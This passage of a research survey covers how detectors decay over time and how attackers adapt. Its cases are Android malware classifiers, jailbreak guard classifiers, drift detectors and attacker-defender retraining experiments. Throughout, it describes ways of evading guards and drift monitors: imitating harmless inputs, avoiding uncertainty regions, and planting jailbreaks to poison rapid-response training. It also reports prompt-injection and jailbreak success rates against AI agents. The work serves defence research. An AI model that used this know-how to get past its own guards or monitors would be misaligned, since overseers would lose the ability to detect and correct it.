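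These recovery figures are probably optimistic. Chen and colleagues simulated the analysts by looking up the verdicts that antivirus products had eventually settled on, so every label arrived immediately and had the benefit of hindsight. The method also did worse on newer apps. With the same 200 labels a month, it missed 28% of malware in a collection from 2019 to 2021, against 40% for the best earlier method. Selective labelling also lets an attacker try to poison the model by submitting odd apps in the hope that the model will select them. Chen and colleagues warn that such apps could shift the model's decision boundary even if analysts label them all correctly.

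### Longer records and uneven decay

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collects over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Its best model, trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, missed 1.7% of other malware from those years, 51% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025. About 37% of the apps are malware, which breaks *TESSERACT*'s third rule and inflates F1, but the false negative rates above don't depend on that share.

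F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024, although the models had not been changed. Haque and colleagues also repeated the experiment on an older collection, where the share of malware that the same type of model missed rose from 22% to 48% and then levelled off at about 45%. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports "striking discrepancies" between two standard Android collections that cover the same period. A figure such as "half the malware missed after two years" therefore depends on both the model and the collection, so somebody else's figure is a poor basis for an update schedule.

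The best model's false positive rate in *LAMDA*, however, fell from 2.7% to 1.3% as the model aged. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less than malware. But *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025 with their 2013 equivalents and found that harmless apps had changed more, especially in how their code is organized. A more likely explanation is that the old model flags only apps that resemble the malware it was trained on, and passes anything unfamiliar, harmless or not. If so, owners who rely on complaints to detect a failing model could miss the failure, because users complain about blocked apps and an aging model of this kind blocks fewer and fewer.

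*McNdroid* also tested Chen and colleagues' method over the longer period. Models trained only on 2013 apps, using the same kind of features, had F1 scores of about 40 out of 100 in 2016 and 2017 and about 30 from 2018 to 2025. With 400 new labels a month, Chen and colleagues' method scored 87 and 71 in those two periods, apparently on the same scale. The new labels helped, but the scores remained below the 96 that the method achieved on apps from 2014.

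A general-purpose AI system might avoid this decay by not learning from old malware. *Moirae* (2026) uses a team of AI agents, with no training on labelled samples, to examine what an app does when it runs. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92% to 62%. The agents still missed about 23% of the 2021 malware, partly because some malware stays inactive during the examination.

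The comparison may also break *TESSERACT*'s first rule. The general training data of an AI model from the 2020s may include security reports about the malware of 2017 to 2021, which could give the model information about the test period that the older detector could not have had. A fairer test would use only malware that appeared after the agents' underlying model finished training.

### Jailbreaks over ten months

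*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to prompts sent to language models. The collection has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries are real messages to a public chatbot. The jailbreaks are general-purpose texts that users can combine with any harmful request, and Piet and colleagues paired almost every one with a different request so that a detector could not simply memorize the requests.

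About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and similar sites, and Piet and colleagues checked them by hand. The other 3,000 come from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. Archived copies of the site show how the votes changed. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the draws favoured those with the most votes, to represent novices who use well-known jailbreaks. The other half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users who follow trends.

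The detector is a guard classifier built from a language model with three billion parameters. When it was trained on the first month's data and never retrained, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. It decayed much more slowly than the Android detectors, but the share of jailbreaks it missed still grew about 27-fold.

Piet and colleagues then let the detector label its own training data. Each week, the current version labelled every new prompt, and the next version trained on those labels. No person labelled anything after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining each week with correct labels did no better.

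This result is surprising because a model that trains on its own mistakes can reinforce them. Chen and colleagues mention that DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that labelled its own data, quickly corrupted its training data with wrong labels. Piet and colleagues attribute their success to slow drift. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to the previous week's that the old version of the model labelled nearly all of them correctly.

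The way the collection was built probably contributed to this result. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 76 distinct texts, so each text appears about 39 times on average with different requests attached. Once the detector had caught a few copies of a text, the rest were easy to catch. Votes also accumulate, so the draws for novices kept selecting older texts that were already popular. Drift in real traffic could be faster or slower than in this simulation.

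### When self-training stops working

Further tests show that self-training depends on the initial human labels. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, it could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. For that case, the table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

| How often the detector retrains | With correct labels | With its own labels |
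|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Every week | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Every month | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Every two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |

With correct labels, retraining every two months was almost as good as retraining every week. When the detector was retrained on labels it had predicted itself, weekly updates helped somewhat and slower schedules hardly at all. At a false positive rate of 1%, every self-training schedule did worse than not retraining at all. A team with a small budget might therefore get more from a few correct labels every month or two than from an automatic weekly update. After a full month of human labels, the schedule mattered less, and monthly self-training matched weekly on the last month of data.

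Selecting uncertain cases worked very well for malware but backfired here. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks when it retrained each week on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about, 0.2% when it retrained on all of them, and 2.0% when it never retrained. Uncertain cases are the most useful for a person to label, but a model labelling its own data is most likely to get them wrong.

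Model size mattered too. A detector about a third as large missed 6.5% of jailbreaks when fixed and 5.4% when trained on its own labels, but only 0.3% when trained on correct ones. The small model could learn the new jailbreaks, but its own labels were not accurate enough to train it well.

### Looking for effects

A detector that learns from its own labels can't learn about an attack that it never flags. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, the active monitor, which looks for what a jailbreak does instead of how it reads. It works in three steps:

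1. It considers only prompts to which the language model gave a harmful answer, according to a separate moderation tool.
2. Another language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests, each of a different kind, into the same surrounding text and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

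The monitor checks for different kinds of harm because the test model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again, which would otherwise make an ordinary harmful prompt look like a general-purpose jailbreak. When this happens, all ten answers contain the same kind of harm, and the monitor does not report the prompt.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. It did worse than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks but better on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the collection. Of those that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of one type and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

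The monitor acts only after the model has answered, so it can't prevent the first success of a new jailbreak. A false positive rate of 1% is also high for a system that checks every user's messages. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who can then add examples to the detector's training data. This would shorten the time it takes to notice a new attack, while the retrained detector would do the blocking.

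### What a replay leaves out

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. They also exclude automated and multi-message attacks, apart from the two machine-generated types they used to test the monitor. The jailbreaks date from 2023 and targeted much weaker chatbots than today's. The 0.3% is therefore good evidence that a guard classifier can keep up with changes in old jailbreaks, but weak evidence about how it would perform against determined attackers targeting a current model.

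The malware records mix deliberate evasion with ordinary change. *DRMD* (2025) points out, for example, that developers keep adding new features to harmless apps. Subtracting the change in harmless apps from the change in malware would not isolate evasion, because malware authors also have to keep up with new versions of Android. The finding that harmless apps changed more than malware does suggest that ordinary change is a large part of the total.

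Time-stamped data mix ordinary change with deliberate evasion, and a method that works against the mixture may do nothing against the evasion. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested Android detectors both on later apps and against programs that altered malware to evade them. Selective labelling scored 49.8 out of 100 over time, but attackers who knew the model still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adversarial training, which adds evasions to the training data, reduced their success almost to zero but scored only 29.5 over time. Simply adding selective labelling to an adversarially trained detector raised the attackers' success rate to 19.4%. A method that maintained both protections together scored 49.0 over time and held the attackers to 0.6%. Time-ordered tests alone would show almost no difference between this method and selective labelling.

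The attacks in a replay also can't adapt to the model under test, because the malware authors and jailbreak writers in these archives were responding to the defences of their own time. Suppose a detector blocks 95 of 100 equally popular jailbreaks. In a replay, it misses 5% of attempts for as long as the mix stays the same. In deployment, people would soon notice which five still work and share them, and the false negative rate could approach 100% without anyone writing a new jailbreak.

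## Detecting drift that an opponent is trying to hide

When people find and share the few attacks that still get past a model, its owner has to notice before starting on a fix. Many owners rely on drift detectors, which raise an alarm when the data or the model's results change. Researchers designed most of them for changes that nobody is trying to hide, such as a new season or a worn sensor.

### Counting errors

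The most direct method counts a model's mistakes. Suppose an email filter handles 100,000 messages a day, and staff label 1,000 of them at random. The filter is normally wrong about 2% of messages, so the staff find about 20 errors a day. By chance, the daily error rate varies with a standard deviation of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) = 0.44%.

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the error rate is more than three standard deviations above normal. Here that means at least 34 errors in a day (a rate above 3.3%), which would happen by chance about once in 400 days. If spammers find a trick that raises the error rate to 5%, the staff will find about 50 errors on the first day, and the alarm will almost certainly go off. If the trick raises the rate only to 3%, the alarm has about a one-in-four chance of going off each day, so detection takes about four days on average.

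The Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the most popular detectors, uses this three-sigma rule (*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, 2021). At a lower warning level, it starts building a new model while the old one keeps making predictions (*Learning under Concept Drift*, 2020).

*Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) points out that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages all errors since the last drift. If the email filter's owner averaged errors this way, then after 100 quiet days the average would take about five days at the 5% error rate to cross its three-sigma limit. Other detectors avoid this by comparing recent errors with older ones.

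### Late and missing labels

If labels arrive a week late, an alarm that would have gone off on the first day goes off on the eighth. At a 5% error rate, the email filter makes about 21,000 additional mistakes during that week. Longer delays can make the alarm useless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision falls by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never went off before the simulation ended.

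*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures label delay relative to the speed of the drift:

ρ = label delay / duration of the drift.

At ρ = 2, the situation that produced a label is gone by the time the label arrives. If spammers replace their trick every week and labels take two weeks, every alarm is about a trick they have already dropped. The labels may still be useful if the trick returns. But faster labels don't always help. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), shorter delays improved an automatic updating system's results on some data streams, but instant labels made its results much worse on another.

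Missing labels can also bias the measured error rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the measured rate is merely out of date if neither the model's decisions nor the correct answers affect which labels arrive and when, but can otherwise be biased. For example, a bank eventually hears from customers about fraudulent payments it approved, but it may never learn whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent.

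### Detectors that need no labels

Detectors can work without waiting for labels by comparing new inputs with old ones or by tracking how often the model is uncertain. Both approaches assume that any drop in the model's accuracy will come with a visible change in its inputs or predictions.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and ranked 14 detectors. When they suddenly rearranged the input features, a detector that monitored only the inputs came first on every dataset. When they changed the correct labels and left the inputs alone, the same detector's average rank was 13.1, while the best detector, which monitored errors, averaged 1.1. The test favoured error-based detectors by giving them every label immediately, but an input-based detector cannot find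 a change that leaves the inputs the same.

This weakness helps opponents whose attacks look like harmless inputs. Opponents can also introduce an evasion slowly, and most of the detectors did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

Label-free monitoring can fail even without an opponent. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

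### A second model that attackers cannot study

Sethi and Kantardzic argue that standard detectors are designed as if drift were a harmless change that retraining will fix, so they miss opponents who learn how a model behaves before attacking it. Their main example is their own detector, MD3, which raises an alarm when more inputs fall in the region where a model is uncertain. An attacker who avoids that region can get past the model without setting off the alarm. German Metox receivers likewise failed to detect aircraft using the 10-centimetre radar.

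Their alternative, called Predict-Detect, works in four steps:

1. Rank the input features by how well they separate harmful cases from harmless ones, and divide them between two models so that both get useful features.
2. Use one model for all decisions and keep the other model's output secret.
3. Track how often the models disagree, and raise an alarm if the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal.
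4. Label a batch of new cases, and retrain both models if accuracy has fallen significantly.

An attacker who studies the system's decisions learns only about the visible model. Attacks that get past that model should therefore often fail against the hidden one, which makes the two models disagree more.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the design on four small datasets. Each test stream contained 20,000 cases, half of them harmful, and a simulated attack began halfway through. The attacker avoided cases the model was likely to be uncertain about. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream.

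| Data | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect | Every label, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 74.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Phishing web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 92.9% | 95.6% |

MD3 did no better than a model without updates because it never raised an alarm. Predict-Detect detected every attack and came within about three percentage points of the fully labelled system, using labels for 2.5% of cases. In longer streams with five attacks in a row, Predict-Detect raised five alarms on each dataset, while MD3 raised two on phishing pages, two on digits and none on the others.

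The Predict-Detect results above come from a version that divides the features afresh after each attack. Redividing them made it slightly more accurate than keeping the original division, but could also let a patient attacker learn about features that used to be hidden. Dividing the features at all lowers accuracy somewhat. On one spam collection, a model with all the features was 96.2% accurate, and the weaker of two models with half the features each was 95.9%. For phishing pages, accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 92.1%.

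The simulated attacker learned only from the system's decisions, but many real opponents have other sources of information. A spammer, for example, also receives ordinary email and could copy legitimate messages closely enough to fool both models.

### Whether robust models make detection harder

Sethi and colleagues claim that when a model is hard to evade, the attacks that succeed are hard to detect. If a model accepts only cases that closely resemble known harmless ones, few attacks succeed, but those that do also closely resemble harmless cases. This may also make them hard to separate from harmless cases in retraining.

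Their experiments compared a restrictive model of this kind with one trained on both harmful and harmless cases. On artificial data with ten features, 4% of attacks got past the restrictive model and 99% got past the other. None of the successful attacks on the restrictive model fell in the region of uncertainty, where a detector such as MD3 might find them, compared with 28% of those on the other model. The restrictive model still looks like the better choice on this data, because an attack on it would have to continue about 25 times as long to do the same damage. On the mouse-movement data, 88% of attacks got past the restrictive model and 99% got past the other, so the restrictive model gave little protection to make up for being harder to monitor.

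Sethi and colleagues also tested a robust model that combined many smaller models and used all the features. On phishing pages, 62% of successful attacks fell in its region of uncertainty, but only 19% did when the attacker tried to avoid that region. Hiding half the features from the attacker raised the share to 56%. About 99% of attacks succeeded whether or not features were hidden, so hiding them made attacks easier to detect but did not stop them from succeeding.

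The evidence that robust models are also harder to repair is weaker. Sethi and colleagues inferred this from where the attacks fell, without retraining the models. In Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, the fully labelled system used a similar robust model with all the features, and it recovered well after each attack. Robustness therefore seems to make label-free detection harder without preventing recovery once labels are available. Neither study included retraining the restrictive model after an attack, so its recovery is untested.

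### A blind spot in comparing periods

Many detectors compare data from two periods, called windows. Hinder and colleagues prove that some drift is invisible to such a detector, however good its statistical test is and however much data it has. Let D_t(S) be the probability that an input at time t belongs to some set S, such as emails with attachments. The detector misses the drift if

average of D_t(S) over window 1 = average of D_t(S) over window 2

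for every set S and every pair of windows it compares. The probabilities can change a great deal within each window, but the comparison uses only the averages. With unlimited data and a test that detects any difference in the averages, this is also the only kind of drift that the detector misses.

Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in water pipes by comparing pressure readings from consecutive time windows. With one-day windows, the detector reacted to weekends, when people use water differently. Week-long windows all contained the same mix of weekdays and weekend days, so the weekly pattern disappeared and the detector reacted mainly to the leak. This blind spot to weekly patterns was useful, but a similar one could in principle hide an opponent's activity.

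Using several detectors with different windows reduces the problem, because drift goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. Detectors that look for change inside a single window do not have this weakness. Results on artificial data matched the theory in all but one of 25 settings. Hinder and colleagues caution that such hidden drift may be numerically unstable, so small deviations might reveal it. A real opponent would also need to know which windows the detectors use and control enough of the data, so this threat is less likely than an opponent simply imitating harmless inputs.

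### False drift

Opponents can also exploit a detector by deliberately setting it off. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, study poisoning in which false data imitates a real change to provoke a harmful update. False data that arrives during a real change can slow the model's adaptation by contradicting the genuine examples. It can also use up the labelling budget, because analysts spend time checking false examples even if they recognize every one.

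Korycki and Krawczyk tested five existing detectors on 12 data streams, each paired with a classifier that updated when the detector raised an alarm. In one experiment, they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the examples. Performance remained acceptable at 5% and 10%, but at higher rates the classifiers' accuracy often approached random guessing. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 groups of 250 artificial examples, each group forming a consistent false pattern. This attack is more dangerous because a consistent pattern looks more like a real change than scattered errors do.

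They also built a detector that learns to reconstruct normal data and raises an alarm when its reconstruction errors follow a new trend. It limits how much extreme examples affect its training. With this detector, accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. But the wrong labels were random, so the experiment did not test the detector against an opponent who designs false data to fool it. If false data looked exactly like a real change, no detector could tell the two apart using the data alone.

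Predict-Detect offers partial protection because it checks newly labelled cases before it retrains. A false alarm then uses up a batch of labels but does not cause an update. This works only if the labellers are trustworthy and can recognize false cases.

### Attacking a classifier and its detector together

A drift detector may still flag an attack that fools a classifier. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, a 2026 University of Toronto paper by Yang, Lie and Papernot, measured how often altered malware got past both. In its tests, a detector ranks a month's programs by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts examine the top 500. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the detector ranks it below the top 500. One of the two collections contained 6,212 programs for the month, so the analysts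 examined about 8% of them.

Altering the malware more could make attacks less successful overall when a detector called CADE was used. Larger changes helped against the classifier, but they could also make the malware less like typical harmless programs, and CADE looks for that difference. Adding more poisoned examples to the training data also sometimes reduced the attackers' success.

Large changes worked better against another detector, Transcendent. It uses a program's distance from the boundary between malware and harmless programs, so a very unusual program can still appear clearly harmless. A drift detector can therefore limit how far attackers can safely alter their malware only if it flags the altered programs as unusual. Analysts who rely entirely on the detector's ranking also never examine the malware it ranks low.

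### Signals that opponents cannot easily control

To detect hidden drift, owners can add checks that do not depend on what looks unusual to a model. They can audit random cases, wait for real outcomes, or plant test cases whose correct answers they know.

| Signal | How opponents can interfere | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, uncertainty or disagreement between models | Imitate harmless cases or cause false alarms | Checking false alarms | Attacks that look normal |
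| Random audits with human labels | Deceive the people who label | Skilled labour | Rare attacks |
| Outcomes observed later | Delay discovery or file false reports | Harm that occurs during the wait | Unreported harm and most blocked cases |
| Planted test cases | Learn to recognize them | Writing and updating the cases | Attacks unknown to the owner |

Attackers can't choose which of their cases a random audit will include, but the audit may miss a rare evasion. If an evasion makes up a share q of the cases that the model passes, the owner needs to check about 3/q of those cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Finding an evasion that occurs in one case per 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 labels, or 38 days' work for a team that labels 80 cases a day. At one case per 10,000, it takes about 30,000 labels, or more than a year's work.

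Targeted audits use labels more efficiently than random ones. Sethi and Kantardzic compared two ways to use 25 labels after an alarm when 5% of the cases were harmful. A random sample contained about one harmful case. A sample that took up to half its cases from those on which the two models disagreed contained about 12. With the second method, the F1 score over the whole stream was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the first. But an attack that fools both models causes no disagreement, so owners should still choose some cases at random.

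Later outcomes, such as a customer's report of a stolen payment, can reveal attacks that auditors would also have mistaken for normal activity. Opponents can corrupt some of these signals. Spammers, for example, reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as legitimate. A bank's confirmed losses are harder to fake than a click on a "not spam" button, but they take longer to arrive. The active monitor for jailbreaks shortens the wait by testing a prompt's effects as soon as the model has answered.

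Planted test cases have no label delay because the defender already knows their labels. A bank could regularly send imitation payments with known signs of fraud through its live system, without moving any real money. If the system suddenly approved them, the bank would know at once that an update or a technical fault had weakened its defences. Catching them all would not show that the system could stop a new kind of fraud. The bank would also have to keep these payments out of the training data, or the model might learn to recognize them without getting better at catching fraud.

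Managers can also use planted cases to estimate how many harmful cases auditors miss. Suppose auditors recognize 70% of the harmful cases that a manager secretly adds to their work. If they also find seven real harmful cases among 1,000 that the model passed, the true number is probably closer to ten, provided planted cases are about as hard to recognize as real ones.

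## Experiments in which attacker and defender take turns

After defenders notice a new attack, they still have to update the model, and attackers will then respond to the fix. To study these longer exchanges, researchers have a simulated attacker and a defender take turns, much as OpenAI uses an automated attacker to harden its agents.

### How the rounds work

A round usually has four steps:

1. The attacker searches for inputs that get past the current model.
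2. The experimenter measures how often they succeed.
3. The defender retrains on those attacks, mixed with harmless examples.
4. The attacker trains against the new model, and the next round begins.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains two language models against each other. It rewards the defender both for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so the defender cannot win by blocking everything.

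Freezing one side shows what the other contributes. *CoDeL* (2026) did this over ten rounds with prompt injections against AI agents.

| Who adapts | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

When only the defender adapted, attack success fell to 4.5% within three rounds. A team that tested its agent only against a fixed set of attacks would have thought the agent was almost secure, even though an adapting attacker could more than double its success rate against an unchanging agent.

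The result also depends on when the experimenter measures performance. Right after an update, the defender faces old attacks and looks strong, but the same model may look weak once the attacker has responded. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter looked good partly because it moved last. A defence described as "co-evolving" can have the same advantage. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cut the success rates of five attacks on a small language model from between 40% and 59% to at most 8%, but in that comparison the attackers had prepared their prompts against the undefended model.

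### Diminishing returns from retraining

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measures how well repeated retraining works when the attacker can respond each time. It studies classifiers that a censor could use to identify the application behind an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets. The attacker is a program that makes blocked traffic look like traffic from a particular allowed application. The person using it may be trying to read banned news, but the contest has the same form as the one between spammers and spam filters.

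In each round, the attacker trained from scratch, and Wu and colleagues recorded how often the current classifier mistook the attacker's traffic for the chosen application. They then labelled the disguised traffic correctly, mixed it with the original training data and trained a new classifier. The attacker could not query the classifier it faced. It practised on a substitute trained on separate data and could learn from examples of the previous round's results.

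| Times the censor has retrained | Attack success | Drop, in percentage points | Success of the strongest rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 19.6 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 10.4 | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.6 | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 3.3 | 17.8% |

Each figure describes the attacker after it has retrained against the new classifier, so the drops measure the lasting benefit of an update. The immediate benefit, against the attack that prompted the update, was presumably larger.

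Each drop in attack success was 53% to 59% as large as the one before. If later drops kept shrinking at that rate, attack success would level off at about 39%, so the censor would gain little from a fifth or sixth retraining.

The same retraining procedure looked much more effective against other attacks, reducing the success rate of the strongest rival to 17.8% and of a simpler one to 4.5%. The main attacker also had an unrealistic advantage, because it saw all 30 packets before altering the first. When it had to alter each packet as it came, it succeeded about 33% of the time on the same kind of traffic instead of 82%, even before the censor retrained. However, the censor kept only the latest round's attacks for training, and might have done better if it had kept them all.

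Changing what the classifier examined worked about as well as four retrainings. When the classifier waited for 50 packets instead of 30, attack success fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, and with 100 packets it fell to 26.1%. The classifier remained accurate on ordinary traffic but took longer to decide. However, the attacker still altered only the first 30 packets, so the experiment didn't test how it would adapt to this change. Removing every feature the attacker could alter reduced attack success to 2.7%, but the classifier's F1 on ordinary traffic fell from 0.97 to 0.42.

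### A series of different attackers

A defender may face several opponents with different methods. In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, an AAAI symposium paper, Rivas and Piplai (2026) trained four attackers against a classifier that looks for malicious network traffic. Each attacker earned rewards for evading the classifier and for altering traffic differently from the others. They attacked one after another, and the defender retrained after each attack, choosing among four methods that required different amounts of human labelling.

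| Attacker | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on mixed traffic | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 84% | 98% |
| Second | 35% | 60% | 92% |
| Third | 7% | 56% | 88% |
| Fourth | 4% | 45% | 92% |

The mixed traffic includes benign traffic and unaltered attacks as well as the new attacks. Accuracy on this mix is probably the fairer baseline for accuracy after retraining, so the last update is better described as a recovery to 92% from 45% than from 4%.

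Rivas and Piplai conclude that the defender adapted mainly to the attacks it had seen and remained vulnerable to new ones. But in their second experiment, a single attacker took three turns in a row, and accuracy under attack fell to 89%, then 32%, then 5%, almost the same as with three different attackers. Giving any attacker another turn against the retrained classifier may therefore have mattered more than bringing in a new one.

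The results also depended on how much attackers could alter the traffic. When the limit was 250 times smaller, the second attacker lowered accuracy only to 99% and the third to 75%, but the fourth still lowered it to 8%. These figures appear to come from a single run, so the differences between attackers could be partly due to chance.

### Old attackers against new guards

A defender can be highly accurate after each retraining without making lasting progress, because it may be exchanging one weakness for another. Dalvi and colleagues' filter did this when it learned and unlearned the same words. To check for this, researchers can save every version of the attacker and the defender, then test each attacker against each defender.

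In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak attacker and a guard classifier take turns. The attacker keeps a collection of strategies, which grew from 50 to 200 during the experiment, and uses the guard's verdicts to decide what to try next. The guard trained for 20 rounds, each on 500 examples, 450 of them harmless. In the tests, the attacker could make up to 60 queries for each harmful request.

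Later attackers did better against earlier guards. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time. Later guards also resisted earlier attackers better, so the guard was improving and not just losing old defenses as it gained new ones. Jailbreaks of kinds that neither side had used in training succeeded 54% of the time against the 50-strategy guard and 26% of the time against the final one. Qi and colleagues prepared those jailbreaks in advance and did not adjust them to the guard, so an attacker who could adjust them would probably have succeeded more often.

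Taking turns accounted for part of this improvement. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that different versions missed, averaged over nine public test sets.

| How the guard trained | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|
| Original guard, without this training | 15.3% |
| Once, on attacks from the final attacker | 10.4% |
| In rounds, against an attacker that never changed | 7.5% or 9.7% |
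| In rounds, against an attacker that also adapted | 5.0% |

About half of the total reduction came from training once on a strong attacker's output, which is much easier to organize than having attacker and defender keep taking turns.

Training on harmless prompts reduced the guard's false alarms. The final guard wrongly flagged 20% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A guard trained on harmless prompts that the attacker had not disguised flagged 41% of that set, and one trained on no harmless prompts flagged 75%. Both of these guards caught more harmful prompts than the final one, so a team that measured only missed attacks would have chosen a worse guard.

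A model trained to resist one attacker may still be vulnerable to another. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against four language models that other researchers had hardened by training attackers and defenders together. It succeeded on 92% to 100% of the harmful requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries. A new attacker could use methods that had never come up in the models' training.

The improvement was less steady in *FORK* (2026), whose attackers could read the guard's refusals and had five attempts. The average success rate across all the saved attackers fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guard's first update and to 32.7% after its second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% over two more updates. The second attacker was the strongest against the third updated guard, ahead of the two that came later. The guard may have lost some resistance to an old attacker while learning to stop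 a new one. These tests used the same cases as the training, so they describe the course of the contest better than they predict performance on new cases.

### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

Twenty rounds of training help little if each round takes months. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes that defenders block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of attacks. The method assumes that a person or monitoring system notices a successful jailbreak afterwards. A language model then writes variants of it that ask for other kinds of harm, and the defender trains on them. The variants inherit the original's label, so nobody has to label hundreds of new examples.

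Peng and colleagues tested five ways to use the variants against six jailbreak strategies:

- writing text-matching rules that block them;
- retraining a guard classifier;
- training a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the guard the most similar known attacks with each new prompt;
- adding a protective instruction to each user's prompt.

Retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the guard had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it also trained on up to 1,000 variants per strategy. The retrained guard refused few additional harmless requests, but it had trained on requests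 from the same collection that the test used.

The defender moved last in this experiment. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance to represent what attackers might do next, but no attacker trained against the updated guard. They note that attackers who know about the method might exploit it. They also warn that rapid response is unsuitable where a single successful attack could cause great harm, because it depends on some attacks succeeding first.

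*Rapid Poison* (2026) tests the method against attackers who want some of their jailbreaks to be caught, because caught jailbreaks become training data. In its setup, each caught jailbreak leads to three training examples on average, so an attacker needs to plant only 18 jailbreaks to control 1% of the guard's training data. A single false or misleading example has a large influence on a defence that learns a great deal from each one.

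### Learning from each successful attack

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea against attackers who adapt. The system does not retrain anything. After an AI agent finishes a task, a second call to the same language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a rule about what to check next time and stores it. For each new request, the agent receives the most relevant rules along with its instructions. The system can therefore update after every successful attack that the judge recognizes.

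Le and colleagues compared jailbreaks prepared in advance with two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which used the agent's responses to revise their prompts within a fixed number of queries. The table gives attack success against agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3, a fixed guard classifier | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
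| Prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 17.8% |

The fixed guard stopped about two-thirds of the prepared attacks that would otherwise have worked, but almost none of AutoDAN-Turbo's. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed more generally that many defences that had looked strong failed once attackers adapted to them.

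Learning from each attack gave a smaller advantage on two other language models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which were harder to attack in the first place. Adaptive attackers succeeded against them 16% to 30% of the time without a defence and 7% to 11% of the time with Self-Evolving Defense. In two of those four comparisons, the best existing defence came within two percentage points of Self-Evolving Defense.

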